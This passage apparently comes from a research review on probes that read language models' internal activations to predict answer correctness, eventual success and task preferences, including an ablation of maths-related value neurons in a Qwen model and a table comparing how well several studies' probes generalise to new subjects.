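Another experiment is consistent with the split between facts and reasoning. When Xu and colleagues set the value neurons from a maths probe to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.0% on MATH500 and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another. The neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but they could carry something the model needs for its calculations rather than an estimate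 of success. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

### Comparison with task preferences

The cross-subject results for these targets use different measures and different ideas of what counts as new:

| Study | Target | Change from training to test | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Human ratings and correct answers | Another dataset | F1 about 0.8 (MT-Bench) | F1 0.58–0.99 supervised, 0.70–0.99 unsupervised |
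| Galatolo and Beloucif, Qwen 3 0.6B | Preference labels | None (random split only) | 58–75% accuracy | – |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, six models | Correct answer | Trivia to other facts, arithmetic and word problems | AUC 0.73–0.83 | AUC 0.59–0.88 facts, 0.78–0.86 arithmetic, 0.50–0.60 word problems |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Eventual success | Competition maths to school maths | AUC 0.69 | AUC 0.69 |

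For both correctness and task preferences, a text encoder does fairly well on familiar subjects, but its performance drops more on new subjects than that of a probe on the model's own activations. Training on varied data also seems to help, since the trivia probe generalised better than probes trained on narrow datasets, and training on several personas improved predictions for new personas.

The two kinds of probe can't be compared directly by their scores. Gemma's preference probe predicts 77% of choices, out of a possible 87% or so. The trivia probes have an average AUC of 0.78 on familiar questions, but a perfect probe could in principle reach 1, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues have each model answer without randomness, so a question's label stays the same. The trivia probes are therefore further from their maximum.

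The failure on word problems also does not imply that a preference probe would fail on maths, because a model can favour problems it gets wrong. Researchers could test how closely the signals are related by applying a preference probe and a correctness probe to the same prompts and checking whether each predicts the other's target after controlling for difficulty.
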